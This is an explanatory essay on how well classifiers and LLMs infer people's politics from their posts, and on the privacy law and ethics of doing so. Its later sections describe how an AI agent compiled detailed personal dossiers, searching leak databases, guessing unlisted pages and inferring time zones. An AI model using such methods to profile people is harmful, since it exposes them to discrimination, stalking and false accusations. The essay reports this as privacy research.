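| Politicians | 397 | 51% | 91% | 37% |
| Declared partisans | 1,837 | 53% | 84% | 48% |
| Ordinary users | 262 | 60% | 68% | 61% |

The result for ordinary users is even weaker than it looks, because a program that always answered "Democrat" would have scored 60%. The last column helps to explain the drop, since ordinary Republicans and Democrats mostly tweet about the same things, unlike politicians from the two parties. The most common hashtag among the politicians, #obama, ranked 568th among the ordinary users.

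Even these ordinary users were unusually easy to classify. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 people and had five paid workers read up to ten political tweets from each of 1,500 of them. They kept a user only if at least three workers agreed on a party, which left about 3% of the 10,000. Most of the others had probably said nothing political, and accuracy on them would presumably be below 68%.

Training on politicians, who are easy to find and label, doesn't solve the problem. A classifier trained that way scored 66% on ordinary users. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 11%, but its table of results gives 66%, and 11% would be far worse than guessing.)

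### Newer models, mostly the same test subjects

LLMs are much better at inferring political views than the classifiers of 2013, but nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with an LLM. Many of the high scores still come from tests on politicians or declared partisans. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) asked GPT-4 to identify politicians' parties from single tweets. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time in the United States and beat human coders in every country tested. *Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a macro F1 of 0.91 for both the United States and Canada, after dropping every user whose profile lacked a party keyword. The Debate.org members whom Lee and colleagues studied had also declared a party.

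Studies that include only users with plenty of data may leave out many moderates. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that, among people who rate the fact-checking notes that users attach to posts on X, the most active were also the most polarised.

Overly tidy test material can also inflate a model's accuracy. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified 98% of statements written in matched left-wing and right-wing pairs, but only 84.5% of statements drawn from a survey of the values of Harris and Trump supporters.

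Among tests of LLMs, the one by Alizadeh and colleagues comes closest to sampling the public, because its participants joined through a survey rather than by declaring a party online. GPT-4o's best score for inferring politics was 59%, and the models inferred politics less accurately than age, gender or social class. GPT-4o also did significantly worse on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. Some of the apparent errors may be due to people changing their views, since the participants described their politics in 2018 and the models analyzed their accounts years later.

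More recent models still make mistakes even when they only have to judge a text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B both reached a macro F1 of 0.81 at recognising positions on eight policy issues. Precision ranged from 85% on environmental protection to 69% on law and order. Both models are fairly small, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

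### Moderates, non-voters and changing language

A program that must choose between two parties will be wrong about everyone who belongs to neither. Guessing votes is even harder, because 26% of eligible Americans had no record of voting in three consecutive national elections. A program that named a candidate for everyone and was right about 90% of the remaining 74% would be right about 67% of eligible Americans.

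Offering a middle category doesn't fully solve this. For Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019) sent 963 American Facebook users to the page that listed the categories the company had assigned them for advertising. Facebook had given 51% of them a political label, split about equally among liberal, moderate and conservative. Of those with a label, 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. The figure was 20% among self-described liberals, 25% among self-described conservatives and 36% among self-described moderates.

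These are users' own opinions of their labels, and "somewhat accurate" is a generous standard. Still, the survey covered a representative sample of users and tested a system that advertisers were using. Facebook had left about half of its users without a political label, perhaps because it had too little evidence about them. A program that had to label everyone would probably have made more mistakes.

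Irony used to be a major source of error. Törnberg found that GPT-4 could often interpret messages that relied on unspoken references, which older classifiers missed. But those messages were politicians' tweets, which are written for strangers. GPT-4 may do worse on ordinary people's jokes, because those may make sense only to friends.

The meanings of words change too. "Woke" began as a Black American word for being alert to injustice, and many conservatives now use it as an insult. A classifier trained on old posts could easily misjudge the politics of people who use the word today. Topics can also become less partisan. A model that has learned to treat criticism of some policy as conservative may keep doing so after both parties have turned against it. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and LLM labels for political news. On strongly partisan topics,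 they agreed about which tone went with which ideology. Where the partisan signal was weak, the zero-shot models appeared to rely on superficial cues.

### When the group is small

Suppose an agency wants to find the members of a political movement that makes up 2% of a population of one million. Its classifier correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members.

- There are 20,000 members, and the classifier flags 18,000 of them.
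- There are 980,000 non-members, and the classifier wrongly flags 98,000 of them.
- Of the 116,000 people flagged, 18,000 are members, which is about 16%.

So a flagged person is probably not a member, even though the classifier is "90% accurate". A program that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of the population but would find no members.

In general, if the group's share of the population is *p* and the classifier is right with probability *a* about members and non-members alike, then:

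share of flagged people who belong = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*))

| Classifier is right about | Group is 50% of the population | Group is 10% | Group is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% of each | 68% | 19% | 4% |
| 90% of each | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% of each | 99% | 92% | 67% |

When two parties are about equally common, the accuracy figure is also the chance that a given label is right. Most published tests meet this condition, and many balance the two groups on purpose. The accuracy figure can't be read this way in a search for a small group, such as extremists or supporters of a minor party.

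The agency could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. To be right about half of the people it flags while still finding 18,000 members, it would have to wrongly flag under 2% of non-members instead of 10%. But a stricter threshold would also miss more members, particularly those who rarely post about politics.

### Other countries and languages

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) combines many of the datasets used to train classifiers of political leaning. The texts are American, so "left" mostly means liberal and Democratic, and "right" mostly means conservative and Republican. A classifier trained on them would do poorly at classifying Poland's Law and Justice party, which has combined generous child benefits with strict limits on abortion.

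Category names can also mislead. Only 18% of Alizadeh and colleagues' initial survey sample lived in the United States, while 43% lived in Britain and most of the rest in Canada and southern Europe. All of them were asked how liberal or conservative they were. In much of Europe, "liberal" suggests support for free markets, as with Germany's FDP, so a model could infer a participant's views correctly and still label them differently than the participant did.

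Persian-speaking users are harder to classify because they don't divide into well-defined parties. *An Evaluation of Language Models for Hyperpartisan Ideology Detection in Persian Twitter* (Omidi Shayegan, 2024) therefore tested models on the simpler task of detecting hyperpartisan users. Small fine-tuned models did considerably better than generative LLMs, both in Persian and in translation. The LLMs did worse with people's tweets than with their bios, and adding the tweets to the bios didn't help. People are most likely to declare their politics in their bios, so this is much the same gap that Cohen and Ruths found in English.

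### Whether a model's own politics affect its labels

LLMs tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that report this, and describes the lean as mild to strong in most leading models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models rated themselves as centrist although their answers to individual propositions were left-wing and libertarian. But a questionnaire can't show whether a model's labels are skewed, because someone with strong opinions can still label a text fairly.

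A better test changes one detail of a text and checks whether the label changes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. One was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They asked two GPT models and two Llama models whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration, first without a party name and then with each of four parties named as the speaker.

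Naming the Greens made the LLMs 14 percentage points more likely to label a statement "positive", and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made them 7 points more likely to do so. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party also affected how ten human coders labelled them, but the names of the two centrist parties did not. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence LLMs more than people. Their evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. The Greens' name shifted the human coders' labels by 22 points and the LLMs' labels by either 14 or 46, depending on the statistical model.

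The Greens favour immigration more than the Freedom Party does, so using the party's name to interpret a vague sentence is a reasonable way to guess the speaker's view, and isn't necessarily a left-wing bias. It does harm when a researcher wants to know what the sentence itself expresses, for instance to find out whether the Freedom Party has softened its language, because the model's output would partly reflect the party's reputation.

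In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, about the sentiment towards the person named. Although the sentences were otherwise identical, the models tended to give more positive labels for left-wing politicians and more negative ones for far-right politicians. The bias was stronger in Western languages. It was also stronger and more consistent in larger models, so better models may not remove it. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the bias somewhat.

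The errors also vary from model to model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had several LLMs label news articles left, centre or right, and found that the models made significantly different kinds of mistake. Qwen and Gemini differed most, while Qwen and DeepSeek were hard to tell apart on some topics. A researcher who switched models halfway through a study could therefore mistake a difference between the models for a change in the news.

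Some errors depend on how people write. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, measured this with a quantity called *equal opportunity*:

chance of finding a stance when group A expresses it − chance of finding it when group B expresses it

One study tested five models, including GPT-3.5, for bias by comparing how often they recognised the same view in different kinds of writing. A hypothetical model that recognised 80% of pro-marijuana posts in simple language but only 65% of those in complex language would score 0.15, while a fair model would score zero. The study found that the models wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana. It also found an association between African American English and opposition to Trump, which its abstract presents as a significant stereotype. But the results section describes very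 little bias of this kind, and the models are old, so the evidence that dialect matters is weak.

LLM labels can be politically skewed, but a model's answers to a political questionnaire won't show by how much or in which direction. To measure the skew, a researcher has to compare the model's labels with human labels on the same kind of text, separately for each political side.

### How far people agree on the labels

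The human labels are uncertain too. Researchers often measure agreement between labelers with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By a common rule, 0.8 or higher is satisfactory and anything below 0.67 is poor.

In the Austrian experiment, each LLM's agreement with the human coders averaged between 0.43 and 0.56. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.68 when the statements carried the Social Democrats' name but only 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's. Agreement among the four LLMs was only about 0.61. Each model gave much the same answers when asked again, and the Llama models' answers were almost identical. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites similar evidence that GPT-4 labels political stance more consistently than people do. This consistency is useful for repeating a study, but a consistent model can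 still make the same mistake every time.

People may find it easier to compare two texts than to judge one alone. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 LLMs place arguments from the British debate programme *Question Time* on a left-to-right scale. When people judged single arguments, they agreed with the models at 0.578, although they were asked only whether each argument was political at all. When people judged which of two arguments was further right, the ranking based on their answers agreed with the best model's at 0.86.

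The two figures aren't directly comparable. The second test used only 100 arguments that every annotator had already called political, and a ranking built from hundreds of comparisons averages out individual disagreements. The second test does suggest that an LLM can put clearly political arguments in roughly the right order, even when nobody could say exactly where each one belongs on the scale.

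### Why totals can be right when labels are wrong

The classifier in the example of the small movement is bad at finding members but could be good at counting them. It flags 11.6% of the population. If the agency knows that it catches 90% of members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it can work backwards:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.116 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.02

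This calculation recovers the correct 2%, but it doesn't show which of the 116,000 flagged people are members. It also depends heavily on the error rates. If the false alarm rate were really 9% and the calculation still used the assumed rate, it would give 0.8%, less than half the true figure. Error rates measured on declared partisans could easily be off by more than one percentage point.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, which consistently lean in one direction. Collecting more data reduces the effect of random errors on a total, but not of systematic ones. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), accuracy and macro F1 can hide the direction of an LLM's errors, which is what matters most when estimating how common something is.

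Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, tried to build an election poll from labels of this kind. They collected accounts that had tweeted about Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 read ten tweets and the profile details from each of 4,459 users, then filled in a survey for each user, covering age, income, education and voting. Paid workers did the same. The table compares the two sets of answers about the 2020 vote for the 3,537 users in the published comparison.

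| 2020 vote | Workers' total | GPT-3.5's total | Same users in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2,197 | 2,134 | 1,906 |
| Republican | 969 | 1,009 | 864 |
| Green or Libertarian | 17 | 28 | 12 |
| Would stay home | 354 | 366 | 71 |

The totals are close, but the workers and GPT-3.5 mostly classified different people as non-voters. Of the 354 people the workers put in that category, GPT-3.5 classified 185 as Democratic voters and 95 as Republican voters. Most of the people it classified as non-voters were people the workers had expected to vote. Nobody asked the users themselves, so it isn't clear whose classifications were right more often.

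Errors about other traits did not cancel out. Cerina and Duch estimate that replacing a human labeller with GPT-3.5 would put about 590 more people in a sample of 1,000 into the group with household incomes above $100,000.

Twitter users also weren't representative of voters. Cerina and Duch divided the electorate into 117,844 small cells by state, age, income and other traits, estimated support for each candidate in every cell, and weighted the cells by size:

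state's vote share = Σ (people in cell × estimated support in cell) ÷ Σ people in cell

The first correction adjusts for having too many young people in the sample, for example, but not for Democrats being more likely to tweet than similar Republicans. A second correction uses national polls to adjust for that difference. If 60% of the sample is Democratic and the polls put the party at 50%, the odds in the sample are 1.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the model subtracts log 1.5, or about 0.41, from the log-odds. The estimate of national support therefore comes largely from ordinary polling, and the tweets mainly add information about differences between groups and states.

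The typical error in estimates of a state's Republican–Democratic margin was 6 points, compared with 5 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. The error was 10 points when GPT-3.5 read only five tweets per person, though for a much larger sample, and 11 points with the workers' labels. But shifting every state's 2016 result by the true national swing gave an error of 3 points. That swing is known only after an election, but the comparison shows how much of a state's result can be predicted from the previous one. The estimates also overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 5 points, so the corrections had not removed all of the systematic error.

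GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it may have included the result. Cerina and Duch accept that this probably affected the model's labels, but they think it implausible that the model adjusted them to add up to the known result, since it labelled each user separately. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* offers a stronger answer, because they used a related method before the 2024 election and got initial estimates close to those of other pollsters.

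All of these corrections apply to groups. If GPT-3.5 wrongly recorded someone as a Republican, weighting the cells could still produce a good estimate for that person's state, but that person's record would remain wrong.

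## Whether inferring someone's politics invades their privacy

A wrong record of someone's politics can obviously hurt that person, but many people would object to an accurate one as well. They feel that a stranger who works out how they vote has taken something from them, whether or not the stranger ever uses it. The argument behind this feeling has four premises:

1. Political opinions deserve more protection than most facts about a person.
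2. A reliable guess at a person's political opinions reveals as much as a disclosure would.
3. Posting in public is not consent to being profiled.
4. Low cost turns profiling from a tolerable practice into a harmful one.

If all of this is right, using software to infer people's politics cheaply from their posts, without asking them, invades their privacy on a harmful scale.

### A neighbour and a firm

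If a neighbour notices your electric car and the magazines in your recycling and guesses that you vote Democratic, he has done nothing wrong, even though his guess may well be correct. Many people who wouldn't mind the neighbour would mind a firm that collected the posts of every adult in the country, guessed how each of them votes and stored the guesses under their names. They would mind even though the firm's guess about you may be no more accurate than the neighbour's.

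If the neighbour writes his guess in a notebook, that is odd but hardly an invasion. If he does the same for the whole street and keeps the notebook for ten years, people will start to mind. If he then lends it to an employer who is choosing between two applicants from the street, most people would say he has wronged them, even if every guess is correct. All he has done since the first guess is keep his guesses, collect more of them and show them to someone else, while his evidence has become no more private and his guesses no more accurate.

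The firm would also be less objectionable if it added up its guesses by county and deleted the individual ones. The result would resemble the opinion poll that Cerina and Duch built from tweets, and few people would feel invaded by a poll. The main objection therefore seems to be to keeping a lasting record with a name on it, rather than to making the guess. A stricter defender of privacy could reply that the firm still examined everyone without permission, and that people have only its word that it deleted anything.

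The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which she set out in 2004, explains these reactions fairly well. In her view, privacy doesn't mean keeping information secret. It means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to know about her depression and perhaps to tell a specialist, but not to tell her employer. Five things describe any such movement of information, and the neighbour and the firm differ on nearly all of them:

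| | The neighbour | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | You | Every adult, including you |
| Who passes it on | You, by living next door | A platform or a data broker |
| Who receives it | One person you know | Any paying customer |
| What kind of information it is | A vague impression | A party label with a probability |
| On what terms | Mutual, and soon forgotten | One-sided, stored and for sale |

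A theory based on existing norms has trouble when those norms change. If firms profiled everybody for twenty years, people might come to expect it, and the practice would seem to fit its setting. Nissenbaum answers that breaking a norm is only a warning sign, and that the next step is to ask whether the new practice serves the people involved and the purpose of the setting better than the old one did. Elections exist so that citizens can choose freely. A party that finds its supporters and reminds them to vote might serve that purpose, while a landlord who screens tenants by party does not. Under contextual integrity, whether political inference is acceptable therefore depends on who gets the result and why.

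### Why political opinions in particular

Democracies adopted the secret ballot partly because landlords and employers used to punish people for how they voted. A list of everyone's probable vote would restore some of their power to do so, even if a tenth of the entries were wrong.

The counterargument is that politics is a public matter. In many American states, anyone can find out which party a voter has registered with, and federal law requires campaigns to disclose the names of people who donate more than $200. Many people would rather reveal their party than their salary, and some put political signs on their lawns. It seems odd to protect an opinion as private when the person who holds it is trying to spread it.

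These examples show that political opinions aren't secret by nature, but they don't show that everyone should lose the choice of whether to reveal theirs. Donation records are public so that voters can see who pays for campaigns, which is no reason to reveal the politics of someone who never donated. Putting up a lawn sign is a choice, and a neighbour without one may have decided to keep their views private.

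Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless a listed exception applies. Health, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation get the same protection, but salary does not.

### When a guess counts as a disclosure

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a guess reveals. If two parties are equally common, learning for certain which one a person supports is worth 1 *bit* of information. A guess that is right with probability *p*, whichever party the person supports, is worth

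1 + *p* × log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. Guesses that are right 61% of the time are worth 0.04 bits, those right 80% of the time 0.28 bits, and those right 90% of the time 0.53 bits. GPT-4o scored 0.61 on single non-political Reddit texts and 0.80 when Lee and colleagues combined each user's texts. If those scores are close to its accuracy, one text revealed very little about its author's party, and the combined texts revealed a bit more than a quarter of what a declaration would.

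On average, current guesses about someone's politics reveal much less than a disclosure would, but someone whose comments make the model very confident may be almost fully exposed. Wrong guesses can also cause harm. For example, a landlord who turns a tenant away because he thinks she is a communist harms her just as much if he is mistaken.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with both points in Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, which concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that Article 9 also protects data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

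That deduction is nearly certain, unlike a guess about party from someone's taste in trucks. The court went further in 2023, in case C-252/21. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta, the owner of Facebook, linking people's visits to other websites with their Facebook accounts. The court held that when such data reveal sensitive information, the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 9 by showing that its guesses are often wrong.

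One objection is that Article 9 could end up covering everything, because almost any data can hint at something sensitive. A shopping list may suggest someone's religion, and a postcode may suggest which party they support. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The court has not said how probable a deduction must be before Article 9 applies. Whether it applies is easier to decide when a company has already made the deduction and recorded it, as Austrian Post did.

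### The party affinities of Austrian Post

Austrian Post, the national postal company, also sells data about people to advertisers. Beginning in 2017, it estimated which Austrians would be interested in election advertising from which parties. VwGH (2021), a ruling of Austria's highest administrative court, describes the method:

1. Polling companies asked anonymous participants about their interest in election advertising, their age, education and income, and where they lived.
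2. The company used these traits to define marketing groups.
3. It calculated how likely the members of each group were to be interested in advertising from each party, using the surveys and regional election results.
4. It assigned each named person to a group and gave that person the group's values for five parties, on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

The company did this without social media posts or a language model. Two teachers of the same age and income on the same street could get identical values even if one supported the Greens and the other the far right. The company had concluded that the values weren't personal data, and there is a reasonable argument for that view, since an average describes a group rather than any one member.

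The court disagreed. It held that the averages became information about those people, accurate or not, once the company had attached them to names and used them to decide who should get which advertising. The VwGH upheld the lower court's ban on using the values without consent. The lower court had reasoned that even a suspected political opinion can expose somebody to the discrimination that Article 9 is meant to prevent.

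The Austrian regulator found in February 2019 that Österreichische Post had processed political opinions without explicit consent, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019), a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. The regulator fined the company €18 million that October. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, a court then discontinued the penalty proceedings, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court revived them, and the lower court set a new fine of €16 million in 2024. The Supreme Administrative Court reduced the fine to €13 million in June 2026 and ended the case.

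One reason for leniency in VwGH (2026) was that the company's data protection staff had reviewed the project beforehand, although they wrongly decided that the values weren't personal data and so never considered Article 9. The court still called this gross negligence. The fine comes to roughly €6 for each of the about 2.2 million people profiled, and part of it was for misusing data about how often people received parcels.

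One man also sued for compensation because the company had assigned him a high affinity for a party he wanted nothing to do with. He said this had upset him and made him feel exposed, although the company had not passed the information on to anyone. According to Constangy's *European Court of Justice rules on compensation and right to access*, the EU court held in 2023 that breaking the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must show actual damage, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. European law thus treats an unauthorised guess about someone's politics as a wrong even if the person can't show that it harmed them.

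### What a public post permits

Anyone may read public material and draw conclusions from it without permission. If profiling involves nothing more than this, it doesn't seem to require consent. For example, a journalist who reads a senator's old posts and concludes that the senator has changed his mind about tariffs has not violated the senator's privacy.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that permission to do something once is permission to do it any number of times. Anyone may look at you in the street, but if someone followed you every day for a year and noted down where you went, most people would call it stalking, even if that person only ever looked at you in public. Someone who wrote about religion on Debate.org in 2010 also could not have agreed to have an LLM analyze the post, because no such model existed.

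A strict consent rule would also seriously hinder research. Barberá could hardly have asked all the Twitter users whose ideology he estimated, and those who agreed would probably have differed politically from those who refused, which would have distorted the estimates. Some subjects would never agree. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how the documentary team BBC Eye used AI agents to study the social media of a Russian nationalist vigilante movement. Requiring the vigilantes' consent would have quickly ended that investigation.

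The GDPR allows research on sensitive data under safeguards set by law, and separately requires member states to make exemptions for journalism. This is close to the contextual integrity view, since a political scientist who publishes totals is a different kind of recipient from an advertiser. However, a file of labelled users can outlast the study it was made for and be just as useful to anyone who gets it later.

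For everyone else, the two most important exceptions are explicit consent and data that a person has "manifestly made public". A woman who writes "I'm a proud Social Democrat" on an open profile has made her political opinion public in this sense. If she posts only about her church and her allotment, she has made those posts public, but arguably not the political opinion that a model infers from them.

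The court has read this exception narrowly. In C-252/21 it held that visiting a political website doesn't make the user's data public, and that clicking a "like" or "share" button does so only if the user has deliberately chosen, for instance in the privacy settings, to let an unlimited number of people see the data.

The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought the dispute behind Case C-446/21, decided in 2024. He had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. The court accepted that this might have made his orientation manifestly public, and left that question to the Austrian courts. But it held that the remark did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, collected outside its platform, to personalise advertising. Meta had also shown Schrems an advertisement for an Austrian politician because its analysis found he had something in common with people who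 "liked" that politician.

Making one fact public therefore doesn't allow companies to use all related data. None of the three cases involved a language model reading public posts, so a company could argue that such posts are different. Even if it won, it would still need a legal basis for processing the data, and would normally have to tell people what it was doing.

### The proposal to change Article 9

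In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have undone much of C-184/20 and removed the protection that the Austrian courts gave to party affinities. The published proposal left out that limit but added an exception for sensitive data that end up in the development or operation of AI systems, provided that developers try to avoid collecting such data and remove what they find.

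The member states have since softened other parts. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) describes the aim as simplification "whilst preserving the same level of data protection". According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, the Council's draft drops the proposed change to the definition of personal data. Austrian Post's defence depended on that definition. EDRi also welcomed the removal of a wider definition of scientific research, which companies might have used to pass off profiling as research.

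By mid-2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed only on the part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act, and that agreement, reached on 7 May, was provisional. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) notes that it would permit some processing of special category data. The purpose is to find and correct bias in AI systems, so it wouldn't legalise a list of voters. The changes to the GDPR were moving more slowly, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) reports, and Article 9 still applied in its original form.

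### How American law differs

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it has used this power against data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with.

Much of that information comes from phones. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) explains that app developers often build in ready-made code from other companies, and that some of those companies have used it to collect location data for sale. In 2019 *The New York Times* obtained such data for over 12 million phones and easily traced a *Washington Post* journalist. In December 2024 the FTC accused the broker Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive information inferred from people's movements, including their political activities. It also accused another broker, Mobilewalla,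 of collecting location data without proper consent. Mobilewalla had used phone data to analyse who attended the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Both companies accepted orders that restrict what they can do with data about visits to sensitive places.

The FTC's main complaint was about how the brokers got the data and whether people had knowingly agreed. A company that openly guesses people's party from public posts would be much harder to challenge on those grounds.

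State laws leave the same gap. California's privacy law lists religious beliefs and union membership as sensitive, but not political opinions, and most other states with such laws also leave political opinions out. California counts an inference about a person as personal information, but its law doesn't cover information that people have made public themselves, which is what a model would read. Californians can use a single request to have every registered data broker delete their data, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026.

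Stricter rules also face a constitutional obstacle. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing what individual doctors prescribed, and it treated those records as speech. A firm could argue that "this person is probably a Republican" is an opinion it has a right to hold and sell. The European approach largely treats the same sentence as a use of somebody's data, and this contrast explains much of the difference between the two systems.

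On 1 September 2026, Politico reported that a series of demonstrations had shown members of Congress how AI can search data brokers' databases and find out within seconds whether an American owns a gun, goes to church or does yoga (story shared on Mastodon by JamesWNeal, 2026). Members of both parties were alarmed. Anyone who knows all three facts about a person could make a decent guess at their politics, even though none of the facts is a political opinion.

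### When a dossier costs $100

A sceptic can argue that the cost of a search has no bearing on whether it is right. If it is acceptable to look up one person, it is acceptable to look up a million, and if landlords misuse the results, the law should punish the landlords. Cheap searches also help people without much money, such as a tenant who wants to check a landlord, while a rich enemy could always afford to search even when prices were high.

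Some practices are harmless only because they are rare. One person with a fishing rod won't empty a lake of fish, but a fleet of trawlers could. In 1989 the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a journalist's request for a man's criminal record from the FBI. Much of the information was already public, but it was scattered among courthouses and police stations. The court let the FBI refuse because a compiled summary threatens privacy in a way that scattered files do not. Lawyers call the protection that comes from scattering *practical obscurity*.

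Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, measured how much of that protection remains. They built an AI agent that starts from a name and enough detail to rule out other people with the same name, then searches sources anyone can query online. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, these sources included paid databases and services that search past data leaks. The agent also guessed the addresses of unlisted web pages and worked out time zones from the timestamps on programmers' code.

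For a direct comparison, three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators could use their normal tools, including AI.

| | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours each | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost, and it answered 15 questions that none of them could. Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators couldn't visit places or interview anyone, as they might in a normal case.

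The researchers also had the agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 per dossier. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words. The 89 people who read theirs in full and completed a survey rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, that would cost about $2,200. One volunteer learned that the agent had uncovered an affair by noticing that two relationships overlapped.

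Almost 97% of these readers found at least one mistake, although a closer check of 20 dossiers found only about 3% of the statements false. These figures are compatible because a dossier with 115 independent statements, each with a 3% chance of being false, has a 97% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ = 0.97). Some errors were funny, such as mistaking a cat's Facebook page for a volunteer's sister. But the agent also wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

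The questions in the comparison were about family, relationships, location and similar personal details, so the 55% and 78% don't measure how well an agent infers political views. Politics might be easier to infer, because people leave so many clues to it, or harder, because a political position, unlike a home address, often has no single right answer. The volunteers' 8.2 was a rating of whole dossiers, so it doesn't measure accuracy on politics either.

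Austrian Post labelled 2.2 million people without an agent, so a crude guess at someone's party was already cheap in 2017. At $100 each, dossiers on the same people would cost $220 million, probably far more than anyone would pay for a list of party affinities. Agents have instead made it cheap to investigate one person in detail. The people most newly exposed are those someone would pay $100 but not $2,200 to investigate, such as a candidate for a school board or an applicant for a sensitive job.

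### Whether people can protect themselves

The simplest defence is never to mention politics, which helps a little, but Lee and colleagues found that people's posts on other subjects still contain plenty of clues. Staying silent would not have helped against Austrian Post's method, which used age, income and address.

People can also rewrite what they post. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich developed a method where one LLM guesses personal traits from a text and another rewrites the text to remove the clues, repeating this until the guesses get worse. "Off to the deer stand after church, hope the diesel starts" might become "Heading out later, hope the car starts". This hides more than deleting names and places does. But the researchers tested traits such as age, income and location rather than politics, and the rewritten post loses most of the detail that made it worth posting. Rewriting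 also can't hide whom a person follows or what friends write about them.

False clues were even less effective in the one case that Paleka and colleagues tested. A volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed their birth year and home town on social media, and altered some dates on LinkedIn. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer was deliberately leaving false clues. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the search by 5%.

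A pseudonym works better, though less well than it used to. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* describes an earlier study of LLMs that match anonymous accounts to real people. The researchers projected that with a million candidates, their system could correctly identify about 35% of users, and 90% of the matches it made would be right. CyberScoop reports that on a harder set of 125 profiles supplied by the AI company Anthropic, a model identified only nine. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, points out that an X account can be linked to a real name without any such matching if its owner uses it just once to log in to a delivery service.

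Platforms can make bulk collection harder by charging for access, limiting how many pages a visitor can load or requiring a login. X's prices have kept researchers out. These measures are less effective against an agent that opens one profile at a time, as the models tested by Alizadeh and colleagues did, and they don't stop brokers who get their data elsewhere.

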